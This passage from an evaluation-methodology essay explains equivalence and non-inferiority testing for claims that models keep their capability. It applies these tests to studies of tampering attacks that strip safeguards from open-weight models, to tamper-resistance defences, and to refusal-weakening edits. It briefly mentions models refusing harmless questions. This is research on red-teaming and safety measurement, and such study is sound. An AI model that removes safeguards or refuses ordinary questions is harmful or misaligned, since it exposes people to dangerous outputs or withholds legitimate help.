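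Across four pairs of original and trained models with seven billion parameters, format accounted for 82% of the reported gain on three multiple-choice benchmarks, or 77% when other language models read the replies instead of scoring programs. For a pair with 32 billion parameters, almost none of the gain came from format. Lyu chose which scoring programs to apply to these benchmarks, so the 82% is not an estimate for published results in general.

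The same method can be used for losses. *zip2zip++* (2026) compares two methods of compressing the text that a model processes, and gives GSM8K scores under a strict rule and a more flexible one. The changes in accuracy, in points, were:

| Model and comparison | Strict rule | More flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, older compression method | −33 | −39 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, newer compression method | −15 | −7 |

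For the newer method, about half of the loss under the strict rule came from formatting. For the older method, the strict rule understated the damage. It marked so many of the original model's correct answers wrong that the model scored 37% instead of 75%, which left little room for the score to fall.

This kind of check takes little effort if researchers save the full text of every reply. They should also count the replies without a readable answer, before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a model goes from 65 right, 33 wrong and two unreadable answers to 55 right, 33 wrong and 12 unreadable. The ten-point drop could be entirely due to format, and someone could find out in a few minutes by reading the 14 replies without a readable answer. After safety training, researchers should count refusals separately, because a model that declines to answer a harmless chemistry question may still know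 the answer.

A change in the format of a model's answers is a real loss to anyone whose software depends on that format. A company that feeds the answers into a database has little use for correct answers that its program can't read. But a clearer instruction or a better scoring rule can often fix this easily, whereas a model that has lost its knowledge of chemistry needs more training.

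## Testing for no meaningful loss

A small check usually misses a modest loss, so finding no significant loss doesn't show that the model kept its abilities, even if researchers chose suitable questions and scored the answers correctly.

Even two identical scores can hide a loss. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) adds a small correction module to a model without changing the model's own parameters. The model answered 144 of 200 MMLU questions correctly both with and without the module, and the paper reports "no measurable degradation". If the two versions disagreed on 14% of the questions, the 95% interval for the change would still run from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 5.2. If they agreed on every question, a loss of more than 1.5 points would be unlikely. The second case may well be closer to the truth, since the module's training keeps the model's output close to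 the original, but the two totals don't show how often the versions disagreed.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a non-significant difference does not prove that two success rates are equal. It claims only that training did not change which questions a model can solve "within the resolution of this evaluation". With 500 to 700 questions per test, that resolution was about two to three percentage points.

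### Margin, non-inferiority and equivalence

To show that a loss is small, researchers have to reverse the burden of proof. They first declare a margin $m$, the largest loss they consider too small to matter. They then suppose that the model has lost at least that much, and look for evidence against this. If $\delta$ is the true net change, a test of non-inferiority tries to reject

$$H_0: \delta \le -m$$

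and a test of equivalence tries to reject

$$H_0: |\delta| \ge m$$

Rejecting the first shows that any loss is smaller than the margin, and rejecting the second shows the same for any gain. In both tests, a small sample makes it harder for researchers to show that nothing was lost, because they can't rule out a large loss with only a few questions.

The usual method for equivalence is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Schuirmann described in 1987 and which is standard in comparisons of generic drugs with the originals. With a measured change $\hat\delta$ and a standard error $SE$, the model has to pass both of these tests:

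$$\frac{\hat\delta+m}{SE} > 1.645 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{m-\hat\delta}{SE} > 1.645$$

The left-hand test rules out a loss of $m$ or more, and non-inferiority requires only this test. The right-hand test rules out a gain of $m$ or more. Each has a 5% chance of passing a model whose true change lies exactly at the margin. Running two tests doesn't raise that chance, because the model must pass both.

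The same procedure works with a confidence interval. The left-hand test can be rearranged as $\hat\delta - 1.645\,SE > -m$, where the left side is the lower end of the 90% confidence interval for the change. A model is therefore non-inferior if the lower end is above $-m$, and equivalent if the whole interval is between $-m$ and $m$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end has a 5% error rate.

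For the model that dropped from 65 to 63 by losing eight answers and gaining six, the 90% interval runs from −8.1 to +4.1 points. With a margin of five points, the researchers have shown neither non-inferiority nor equivalence. They haven't shown a loss either, so the check was inconclusive.

If the same proportions held over 2,000 questions, the 90% interval would run from −3.4 to −0.6. The researchers could then say that the model had become worse, but by less than five points. A change can be both statistically significant and within the margin. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) reports an example in its comparison of a reduced form of LoRA with the full form. On HellaSwag, one model scored 0.73 points higher with the reduced form. The difference was highly significant, yet the two forms were equivalent within a one-point margin.

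### Which claim needs which test

Most claims of preserved capability need a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the model has not become meaningfully worse. An improvement in chemistry, for example, would be no reason to reject a safety measure, and an attacker would welcome it. An equivalence test would count that improvement against the claim, and it also requires more questions.

Equivalence is the right standard when a change in either direction would undermine the conclusion. Suppose fine-tuned models give more detailed answers to dangerous questions, and researchers attribute this entirely to weaker refusals. They need to rule out that the models became more capable. Equivalence is also the right standard when researchers experiment on a compressed model and want the results to hold for the original.

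The choice between testing for equivalence and non-inferiority can change the conclusion drawn from the same results. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three reasoning models to write common phrases such as "Let me reconsider" in fewer units of text, which shortened their reasoning by 8.1% on average. To check for lost accuracy, they ran five mathematics benchmarks five times each before and after fine-tuning. They averaged each question's results before and after, took the difference and tested for equivalence within two points. The table shows five of the 15 comparisons. Its non-inferiority column applies the same two-point margin to only the lower end of each interval.

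| Model and benchmark | Change (points) | 90% interval | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | −0.1 | −1.0 to +0.8 | Shown | Shown |
| Qwen3-30B, OlympiadBench | +1.5 | −0.1 to +3.1 | Shown | Not shown |
| QwQ-32B, Minerva | −0.5 | −2.2 to +1.2 | Not shown | Not shown |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | +0.2 | −5.2 to +5.6 | Not shown | Not shown |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, MATH-500 | −3.3 | −5.4 to −1.2 | Not shown | Not shown |

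Of the 15 comparisons, three show equivalence and four show non-inferiority. Qwen3-30B fails the equivalence test on OlympiadBench only because its score may have improved by more than the equivalence margin.

Zhao and colleagues classify three comparisons as equivalent, 11 as inconclusive and one as a failure. In their abstract, they combine the first two groups and report that accuracy was "equivalent or inconclusive" in 14 of 15. That total is poor evidence of preserved accuracy, because inconclusive results become more common as tests get smaller. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and with enough benchmarks of that size a researcher could reach 15 of 15 without showing that accuracy was preserved.

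The interval for the DeepSeek model excludes zero, so the loss is probably real, but it could be as small as 1.2 points. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that the loss exceeds the margin. Most of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning itself. In a control experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered the model's accuracy from 78.1% to 75.2%, while the new method lowered it to 74.8%.

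### How many questions the tests take

For these tests, power means the chance of passing when the model's true accuracy hasn't changed. With 100 questions and a discordance rate (the share of answers that differ in correctness) of 0.14, the standard error is 3.74 points. To pass the test of non-inferiority, the measured change must be above $-m + 1.645\,SE$. An unchanged model's measured change is above $-0.842\,SE$ 80% of the time. Setting the two equal gives the smallest margin with 80% power:

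$$m = (1.645+0.842)\,SE = 2.49 \times 3.74 = 9.3\text{ points}$$

A check with 100 questions can therefore reliably show only that a model has lost less than about nine points. If the largest acceptable loss is two points, the fine-tuned model would pass only if its measured score rose by more than four. The check cannot establish equivalence within five points, whatever the scores are, because the 90% interval is more than 12 points wide and would have to fit within a 10-point range.

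The next table gives the smallest margin that an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing, again at a discordance rate of 0.14.

| Items | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.3 points | 10.9 points |
| 250 | 5.9 points | 6.9 points |
| 560 | 3.9 points | 4.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 14,000 | 0.8 points | 0.9 points |

Solving for the number of items $n$ gives the formula that Singh uses for planning, where $d$ is the discordance rate:

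$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Singh takes the discordance rates from his collection of published results on compressed models. At the median rate for MMLU, the formula requires 962 items for a margin of three points, 2,164 for two points and 8,656 for one point. GPQA is much harder than MMLU, but compression changes a smaller share of its answers, so a two-point margin requires only 749 items. GPQA has only 448. Running all of them gives a model's score on GPQA but leaves too much uncertainty about its skill at similar questions for a two-point margin.

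Singh presents these figures as giving 80% power for equivalence, but they give 80% power for non-inferiority and only about 60% for equivalence. An unchanged model can fail the equivalence test if its measured score falls too far or rises too far by chance. At the sizes Singh gives, each of these happens 20% of the time, and the term 0.842 allows for only one of them.

Singh's appendix explains why 1.645 is the right value for a one-sided test at the 5% level, but leaves 0.842 unchanged. A later appendix also keeps 0.842 when it extends the formula to graded scores. Reaching 80% power for equivalence requires limiting each kind of failure to 10%, which means replacing 0.842 with 1.282. This change increases every required sample size by about 39%.

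| Margin on MMLU | Singh's figure (80% power for non-inferiority) | Items for 80% power for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 962 | about 1,330 |
| 2 points | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| 1 point | 8,656 | about 12,000 |

With the correction, detecting a difference takes fewer items than certifying equivalence at the same size, the reverse of what Singh remarks in passing. At this discordance rate, a two-sided test needs about 2,750 items to detect a two-point change, compared with 3,000 for equivalence. Singh's published figures are still correct for a capability check that only needs to show non-inferiority.

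All these numbers apply only if the model has not changed. Singh points out that a real loss uses up part of the margin. If fine-tuning lowers the score by one point and the margin is two, the test has to distinguish a one-point loss from a two-point loss. Showing non-inferiority then takes 8,656 MMLU items instead of 2,164.

### What developers declare

Singh also audited how developers of compressed models support claims such as "negligible" loss. He collected 17 claims from research papers, official model descriptions and software documentation, and excluded one because the quoted text did not appear in the source. The developers had not declared a numerical margin in advance for any of the remaining 16. Ten of these claims included no number, and the other six included only a measured result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model had kept.

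The developers had set no standard, so Singh applied his own margin of two points. Five claims lacked the information he needed or used a measure his method can't handle. Of the other 11, ten came from tests with enough questions. The exception came from the paper that introduced GPTQ, whose test had 1,838 questions but needed 2,010, though this result depends on a discordance rate that Singh had to estimate. Correcting the formula would not change the verdict on the ten, because at the estimated discordance rates each of their tests could detect a change of one point or less.

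Many of these developers had therefore collected enough evidence but never said what they were using it to show. Their claims are also hard to check, because none of them released item-level results for these tasks. Results for a few thousand items would take up only a few megabytes.

Singh does not call any of the claims false, and 16 cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is. AI agents extracted the claims in two passes, and Singh resolved the disagreements without a second human reader. The finding that no margin existed is probably more reliable than the rest, because he also searched the full text of every source for statements of tolerance.

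In his larger collection of 1,707 comparisons, about 71% showed neither equivalence within a margin of two points nor a significant difference. Most of the comparisons cover a single MMLU subject, often with only one or two hundred questions, so the high share of inconclusive results reflects small tests as much as it does compression.

### Who sets the margin, and on what grounds

Researchers have no agreed margin for language models, so they usually choose their own. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tested whether preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, had damaged three other abilities. Before the main experiment, Yuan set a margin of five percentage points, or eight of the 160 questions in each test, and acknowledges that this was a personal judgement. A task passed only if its 90% interval was within the margin both when calculated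 across the eight training runs and when calculated across questions. At least seven of the runs also had to be within the margin individually.

Extracting facts from financial documents passed easily, with a loss of 0.6 points. Sorting requests into five categories lost 30 points. The third task, writing commands for other software, lost 3.5 points. Its interval across training runs stayed within the margin, but its interval across questions reached −5.3, so Yuan did not claim equivalence. The task would have passed if the analysis had considered only the training runs.

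The third task also shows why a margin set in percentage points can be too generous. The model got 98.75% of the commands right before training and 95.23% afterwards, so its error rate nearly quadrupled, from 1.25% to 4.77%. A six-point margin would have allowed this drop, but a company that runs thousands of such commands a day would notice it.

Low scores cause a similar problem. A two-point drop is a relative loss of 3% from a score of 65, but more than 12% from a score of 16. On a four-option test, a model that scores 30% is five points above chance, so a two-point drop removes 40% of its advantage over chance.

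A relative margin can suit such cases better. If the claim is that a model keeps at least 95% of its accuracy, researchers can calculate

$$u_{\text{after}} - 0.95\,u_{\text{before}}$$

for every item, where $u$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The claim holds up if the 90% interval for the average lies above zero. For the drop from 65 to 63, the average is +1.25 points, so the measured scores meet the standard. But the interval runs from −4.8 to +7.3, so 100 questions can't establish the claim. Taking 5% of the original score as a fixed margin would be simpler, but it would treat that score as exact.

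Some researchers base the margin on noise. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), a study of making image models forget a category, uses a margin of five points, both because results already vary by three to four points between training runs and because an attacker would not care about a smaller difference. The second reason is much better because it concerns the consequences of a loss. If the margin depended only on noise, a sloppier experiment would be allowed a larger loss. Averaging over many training runs can also reveal a loss smaller than the variation between single runs.

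*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that a bound on the change in one training round does not limit how far smaller changes can accumulate over many rounds. Comparing every version with the original model, instead of with the previous one, keeps such losses from adding up unnoticed.

Researchers who claim no meaningful loss benefit from a wide margin, so readers have reason to apply their own. They can do this if the researchers publish the 90% interval. A hospital that uses a model for medical questions may insist on a margin of one point, while a researcher who only wants to know whether a model still works may accept ten.

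### Margins chosen after the results

Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the scores can always find one that the model passes. For the drop from 65 to 63, the model passes at any margin above 8.1 points. *MoE-Sieve* reports its six comparisons at three margins. Four show equivalence within one point, five within two and all six within three. Reporting all three margins is honest, but someone who had chosen the three-point margin after seeing the results could have claimed equivalence in every comparison.

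The smallest margin that a result would pass is still useful if researchers describe it correctly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls it an exclusion bound. The results on the hundred questions exclude a loss of more than 8.1 points at the usual 5% level, but researchers can't tell from the data whether a loss of 8.1 points would be negligible. In his study of disposition drift, Kaplan compares such bounds with a reference value of five points, which he says he had not set before the measurements.

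Singh got this point wrong for a time in his own audit. He first used a margin of two points for every claim and found that one of 12 rested on too few questions. He then set each group of developers' margin to the largest loss that group had reported, which raised the count to five. He withdrew this second analysis because those losses were measured results that no one had adopted as a standard. After he returned to the two-point margin and made some other corrections, the count was one of 11.

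### Checks with a known answer

A faulty test can also make two versions of a model look equal. In *Safe Error Correction for Language Models*, both versions scored 0 out of 200 on HellaSwag because the scoring program expected a single letter and the models wrote whole sentences. The paper excludes this result, but equal scores caused by a less obvious fault could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model had lost no capability.

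Two kinds of control help catch such faults. In a null comparison, the true change is zero, so the test should find a difference only as often as expected by chance. In a planted-loss comparison, researchers test a version of the model they know is worse, and the test should detect the loss.

Kaplan's study of disposition drift includes both a comparison with no change and one with a planted change, though it measures tendencies such as self-interest instead of capability. He sampled answers from each of 40 model configurations twice. On the self-interest questions, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. To plant a change, he fine-tuned a model on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. His baseline was the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, which separates the effect of harmful content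 from that of fine-tuning in general. When all the answers were harmful, the share of acceptable replies to the self-interest questions fell by 12 points (95% interval, 8 to 17), which showed that the test could detect a real change.

With 75% harmful answers, Kaplan found no significant change, and the 90% interval lay within three points of zero. But the model had reasoned at length before replying. With reasoning switched off, its share of acceptable replies was 30 points below the baseline. A demonstration of equivalence holds only for the settings tested. Kaplan also found that the unchanged model's results varied by up to about three points between server sessions. Comparing the original model with itself within one session would miss that variation, so researchers who test the original and fine-tuned models in different sessions should rerun the original across sessions too.

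An earlier paper on the quality of models' answers, Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), is closer to a capability check. Kaplan had another AI model grade answers from 1 to 7, and set a margin of 0.3 grade points before the main run. One of his null comparisons used a faster way of generating text that in theory leaves the probabilities of a model's answers unchanged. During development, this control exposed two software faults that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

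Kaplan used two versions of the model that skip some of its layers as planted losses. He had previously measured their losses at 0.59 and 1.05 grade points. The new test detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but they were about twice as large as he had predicted. He attributes this to a different way of sampling answers and to the addition of multi-step problems. A planted loss can confirm that a test detects damage, but its size may differ on a different set of questions.

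Researchers can plant a loss in a capability check by testing a compressed version of the original model that is known to score five points lower on the full benchmark. One trial would reveal little, because at a discordance rate of 0.14, a check with 100 questions misses a five-point loss about 73% of the time. But if researchers have both versions' answers to the full benchmark, they can draw thousands of random subsamples of 100 questions and count how often the test detects the loss. This measures the planned check's power without running either model again.

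## Claims that an attack or a safety measure preserves capability

TamperBench (Hossain et al.), which measures how easily people can remove a model's safeguards, uses a capability check to decide which attacks count as successful. An error in the check can therefore change both which result the researchers report and how much capability they think the attacked model kept.

### A capability limit in a search for harmful models

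Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, against nine kinds of deliberate or accidental tampering. For eight of the nine, they tried 40 training configurations on each model. An AI grader scored every altered version's replies to a set of harmful requests between 0 and 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were. Every version also answered 560 MMLU-Pro questions.

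The researchers discarded any version whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had dropped by more than 10% of the original score, then reported the most harmful version that remained. They set this limit because a search for harmfulness alone can end with a model that complies with everything but has lost most of its ability. Even with the limit, the most harmful version of each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness.

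The limit is sensible, but the researchers apply it to the measured loss, which differs from the true loss. A model with 45% accuracy gets 252 of the 560 questions right, and the limit allows it to lose 25 of those answers, or about 4.5 points. If the altered version and the original disagree on 15% of the questions, the standard error of the change is 1.6 points. A version whose true loss is 4.5 points will pass about half the time. The researchers would need a measured loss of no more than about 1.8 points to show by a non-inferiority test that the true loss is below 4.5 points.

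### Versions that pass by luck

Suppose a version has a true loss of 6.5 points, which is 14% of the original score. It passes if its measured loss comes out at least two points too low. With $\Phi(z)$ as the share of a normal curve that lies below $z$, the probability is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{4.5-6.5}{1.61}\right)=\Phi(-1.24)\approx 0.11$$

One such version is unlikely to pass, but a search produces many. If ten of the 40 versions have a true loss of 6.5 points and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

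$$1-(1-0.108)^{10}\approx 0.68$$

or about two times in three.

The errors are probably not independent, because all the versions answer the same 560 questions. If few of those questions have answers that fine-tuning easily disturbs, every version will look better than it is. The researchers also compare every version with the same original score, so an error in that score affects all the measured losses. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of the ten versions passes falls to about 42%. If the errors are identical, all ten pass or fail together, and the chance falls to 11%. Several passing versions are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, since one lucky set of questions could explain them all.

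Whether a version that passes by luck is reported also depends on how harmful it is. Suppose the other 30 versions have a true loss of three points. About 25 of them will pass, along with about one of the ten more damaged ones. If harmfulness is unrelated to lost ability, the reported version will be one of the ten about 4% of the time. If the more damaged versions are always more harmful, the reported version will be one of the ten whenever any of them passes. If the errors are independent, that happens 68% of the time.

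Across 48 combinations of model and attack, larger increases in harmfulness tended to go with larger losses on MMLU-Pro, with a rank correlation of −0.39. This moderate correlation compares different models and attacks, not 40 versions of one model. Raising the limit on capability loss from 10% to 20% also let more harmful versions through, especially for two small Qwen3 models. The program that proposed new configurations optimized only for harmfulness, and the researchers applied the limit afterwards, so this kind of search can easily produce many versions just beyond the limit.

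The check can also reject acceptable versions. A version with a true loss of three points should pass, but it will fail about 18% of the time. If the rejected version was the most harmful acceptable one, the published score will understate what an attacker could achieve.

None of this seriously threatens the main finding that all 21 models are vulnerable, because a model that has lost 14% of its accuracy instead of 10% is nearly as dangerous. Comparisons between attacks with similar scores are less reliable. The three most effective kinds of attack had average harmfulness scores of 0.84, 0.82 and 0.81, and a few lucky or unlucky results at the limit on accuracy loss could change their order.

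Selection can also bias the harmfulness scores. Fraser and colleagues found that seemingly trivial changes to fine-tuning can noticeably alter a model's safety results. Some of that variation is real, and an attacker can keep the most harmful version. But part of any score is measurement error. If 40 versions were equally harmful and their errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the true score by about 2.2 standard errors on average.

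### A second test on fresh questions

Researchers can correct for this selection by retesting the chosen version on questions that weren't used to choose it. MMLU-Pro has more than 11,000 questions left after the first 560. The original model has to answer the new questions too, so that the comparison stays paired.

Another 560 questions would help, but a version with a true loss of 6.5 points would still pass about 11% of the time. With 2,000 new questions, it would pass only 1% of the time, and a version with a true loss of three points would fail only 4% of the time. Testing the 168 selected versions and the 21 originals on 2,000 more questions each would take about 380,000 answers, a tenth of the roughly 3.8 million MMLU-Pro answers used in the search for all 21 models.

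If the selected version fails the second test, researchers can report its new estimated capability loss or test the next most harmful version. Testing one version after another on the same 2,000 questions would gradually bring back the selection problem, so they should limit the number of attempts or draw new questions each time. They should also use new harmful requests to estimate the selected version's harmfulness.

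### Whether other abilities fall with MMLU-Pro

Hossain and colleagues used MMLU-Pro alone for their limit, and they give evidence that it can substitute for other tests. The MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10% in 28 of the 48 combinations of model and attack. In 79% to 89% of those cases, depending on the test, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming also fell by at least 10%.

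This shows that a large loss on MMLU-Pro usually comes with losses elsewhere. But the limit selects models without a large loss on MMLU-Pro, and the 28 cases don't show how often those models had large losses elsewhere. For example, if the mathematics score fell by at least 10% in 24 of the 28 cases and in ten of the other 20, the published figure would be 86%, but a model that passed the MMLU-Pro limit would still have an even chance of a large loss in mathematics.

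The correlations across all 48 combinations are more informative because they include the cases in which MMLU-Pro scores held up. Changes on MMLU-Pro had rank correlations of between 0.46 and 0.69 with changes in mathematics, conversation, two programming tests and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. These correlations are strong enough to be useful, but too weak to rule out that a model kept its MMLU-Pro score and lost something else. Changes on LAB-Bench, a test of skills in biology research, were unrelated to changes on MMLU-Pro.

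WMDP scores usually moved in the same direction as MMLU-Pro scores but by less. An attacked model may therefore keep more of its hazardous knowledge than its MMLU-Pro loss suggests, so the limit on that loss could also exclude versions that are still dangerous. Hossain and colleagues say that combining several capability tests is the most robust choice.

### Collapses that a small check reveals

Small checks are very good at finding severe damage. When Hossain and colleagues removed the capability limit, their search selected a version of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%. A 41-point loss on just 100 questions would be nearly eight standard errors from zero, even if the original and selected versions disagreed on 45% of the questions.

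A defence called TAR trains a model against simulated attacks so that its safeguards are harder to remove. On the same 560 questions, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 45%, and the public version with TAR scored 18% before anyone attacked it. Part of the drop came from answer format, because in 22% of its replies the TAR model wrote out an option's text without its letter and the scoring program could not match the answer. When an AI grader read the replies instead, the score rose to 24%, so most of the drop remained. (The paper's main text attributes eight points of the drop to format, while this regrade accounts for six.) In a wider check, the AI grader agreed with the scoring program on 98.4% of answers, so format probably had little effect on most other models.

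*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, describes the method as "preserving high Retain MMLU" scores. Hossain and colleagues cite the paper's own figures, which show the MMLU score falling from 67.3% to 54.7%. Several competing defences kept scores of 65% or more, though they gave less protection after an attack. A loss of 12.6 points on a benchmark of this size is far too large to be chance, so the disagreement is about how large a loss is acceptable. Someone who badly needs a safeguard that survives tampering might accept this one, but few readers would expect a loss that large from the word "preserving".

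*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) also found the damage, with an even smaller test. It used 100 fixed questions from each of three capability benchmarks and tested models repeatedly during an attack. The TAR model's accuracy averaged about 14% over the whole attack. Guessing on four-option questions would give about 25%, so unreadable or missing answers probably explain part of this result too.

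A limit on how much capability an attack may remove is nearly meaningless once a defence has destroyed the score the limit is based on. In TamperBench, two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%, below the 10% expected from guessing at random among ten options. A 10% relative limit on such a score allows an attack to lower it by only four or five correct answers out of 560, but the model has hardly any measured ability left to lose.

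Hossain and colleagues read the replies and found that the CTRL model kept repeating an answer from one of the worked examples in the prompt. CTRL rewrites its training examples before using them, but fine-tuning on the same data without the rewriting produced the same behaviour. The loss still affects anyone using this version of the model, but it is weak evidence against rewriting the training examples.

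### Five other studies

Most published claims involve much smaller changes. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing safeguards did not significantly change models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) makes claims about both an attack and a safety measure. It reports that editing models' parameters to weaken refusal left general capability intact, and that training models to recognise replies someone had manipulated left MMLU scores within a few points of the original.

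Two further studies concern safety training. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that their defence, which is meant to avoid needless refusals, lowered capability by no more than 1.5%. *Beyond Creed* (2026) compares safety training examples written in different styles and reports that the most effective style did not reduce general capability. The table also includes TamperBench and the study by Dahlgren and Muhamed.

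| Study and claim | Items | Reported change | Uncertainty given with the claim | Same items for both versions | Margin given with the claim | What the data support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: attacked models largely keep their ability | 560 | Loss of at most 10% relative | None | Yes | 10% relative, applied to the measured loss | Most ability on MMLU-Pro survives, but some true losses may exceed the limit |
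| Dombrowski and colleagues: removing safeguards does not significantly change accuracy | Nearly 4,000 multiple-choice, 100 open questions | Little change in accuracy; fine-tuned models' open answers 10 to 30 points worse | None | Yes | None | Models still recognise right options, but fine-tuning made open answers worse |
| Nguyen and colleagues: weakening refusal leaves capability intact | 1,000 | Loss of up to 2.1 points | None | Yes | None | Little or no loss in five models, probably a small one in the sixth |
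| Nguyen and colleagues: training to recognise manipulation has little effect on capability | 500 | Loss of up to 4.8 points | None | Yes | None | Probably real losses in two models under one training method, little change elsewhere |
| Zhang and colleagues: the defence costs at most 1.5% | Full benchmarks, such as 10,042 for HellaSwag | Loss of up to 2.4 points | An error for each score | Yes | None | A clear loss on one benchmark for one model, small or uncertain changes elsewhere |
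| *Beyond Creed*: the best style of safety example costs no capability | MMLU and ARC-Challenge | Differences of up to 0.24 and 0.94 points | None | Yes | None | The styles have similar costs, but the cost of the training itself remains open |
| Dahlgren and Muhamed: one defence gives a better balance than no defence | 100 from each of three benchmarks | A lead of 0.005 on a combined score | None | Yes | None | The collapse of TAR, but no reliable ranking of close models |

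### Working out the missing uncertainty

A reader can sometimes estimate how precise a check was even if its authors give no interval. Nguyen and colleagues tested nine models after each of three kinds of training, always on the same 500 MMLU questions for a given model. For two of the three kinds of training, none of the 18 scores moved by more than one point, and the typical change was 0.46 points. If the true changes were zero, the discordance rate $d$ would satisfy

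$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{500}}=0.0046, \qquad d\approx 0.01$$

Real changes would add to the spread, so the average discordance rate is unlikely to be much above 1%, far below the 14% assumed in earlier examples. At 1%, the 90% interval extends only 0.8 points on either side of a measured change. These 18 results are therefore fairly good evidence that any losses on MMLU were below about two points, though the discordance rate could be higher for some models.

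The third kind of training lowered the scores of two Llama models by 4.8 and 4.4 points, or 24 and 22 answers. These are the largest losses among 27 comparisons, so a test of their significance should correct for that number. After the correction, the larger loss would still be significant if no more than about 12% of the answers had flipped between right and wrong, and the smaller one if no more than about 10% had. Few answers seem to have flipped elsewhere, so both losses are probably real.

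The same reasoning applies to the edit that weakens refusal. Five of the six models changed by less than one point on 1,000 questions, but Qwen3-32B dropped from 74.7% to 72.6%. That loss is probably real, because the small changes in the other models suggest that few answers flipped. An attacker would hardly notice it, so the claim that the edited models remain capable holds up well. The loss would be a bigger problem for a developer who had promised that an edit would not reduce capability at all.

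Zhang and colleagues print an error beside every capability score. They describe it as the standard deviation over three runs, but the values almost exactly match the standard error from the choice of questions. For a score of 83.73% on HellaSwag's 10,042 items, the standard error formula for a single score gives 0.37 points, and for 42.61% on GSM8K's 1,319 items, it gives 1.36. Both match the printed errors. The errors therefore seem not to measure how much results vary between training runs.

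The benchmark scores are still useful for checking the claimed 1.5% limit. On HellaSwag, the defence lowered a Mistral model's score from 83.73% to 81.30%. This loss of 2.4 points is 4.5 standard errors even if the two scores are treated as separate samples, and comparing them question by question would probably make the evidence stronger. The Mistral model lost only 0.8 points on average across all six benchmarks, so the limit may refer to the average. No Llama 3 score fell by more than about half a point.

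Readers can also use published score differences to infer how many questions researchers used. The ARC-Challenge test set has 1,172 science questions. *Beyond Creed* reports differences of 0.94 and 0.68 points on ARC-Challenge, which match 11 and eight answers on the full set, so the comparison probably didn't use a small subsample. But it compares fine-tuned models with one another, so if every style of training had lowered scores by five points, the scores would still be close together.

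### Close rankings from 300 questions

Dahlgren and Muhamed combine safety and capability into a single score. At each point $t$ during an attack, they multiply the two:

$$\text{score}(t)=\text{safety}(t)\times\text{capability}(t)$$

The combined score is safety multiplied by capability, averaged over 500 training steps. Safety is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on the three general benchmarks. Because the two are multiplied, a defence that destroys the model's capability scores low even if the model is safe, which is why TAR came last among the 11 models.

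The method cannot settle close comparisons. A Llama 3 model with a defence called LAT scored 0.321, and the undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316. Dahlgren and Muhamed describe the defended model as better, but changing one ordinary training setting moved the undefended model's score from 0.314 to 0.292, a change more than four times the gap between the models. The two models also come from different Llama releases, so even a larger gap might not be due to the defence.

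They also found that models sometimes recovered temporarily during an attack, so they recommend repeated testing, which can reveal damage that a single final test would miss. But with 300 questions and a discordance rate of 0.14, a change in average accuracy has a standard error of 2.2 points. A recovery of less than about four points could be noise. The MMLU questions came from only five subjects, which may increase the uncertainty and leaves most of the benchmark untested.

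### When a missed loss exaggerates an attack

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate how dangerous a model is by multiplying its accuracy on WMDP by the share of dangerous requests it fulfils. Suppose an attacked model has a measured accuracy of 70% and fulfils 95% of requests, which gives 0.67. If the check missed a two-point loss, the true accuracy is 68% and the correct result is 0.65. The estimate is only about 3% too high, so more questions of the same kind would hardly improve it.

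A loss in an ability that the check does not measure can matter much more. To measure accuracy, Dombrowski and colleagues counted the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. This keeps refusals and odd formatting from lowering the score, but the model never has to write an answer. When they asked 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model grade the written replies, fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 points lower than the originals. The gap was smaller in larger models. Models trained only on harmless examples also did worse, so the loss seems to come at least partly from fine-tuning itself.

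If a model that recognises the right option 70% of the time can write a correct answer only 50% of the time, its danger score should be 0.48, but the published method would give 0.67, which is 40% too high. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how well the quality of a model's answers to trivia questions predicts the quality of its answers to dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

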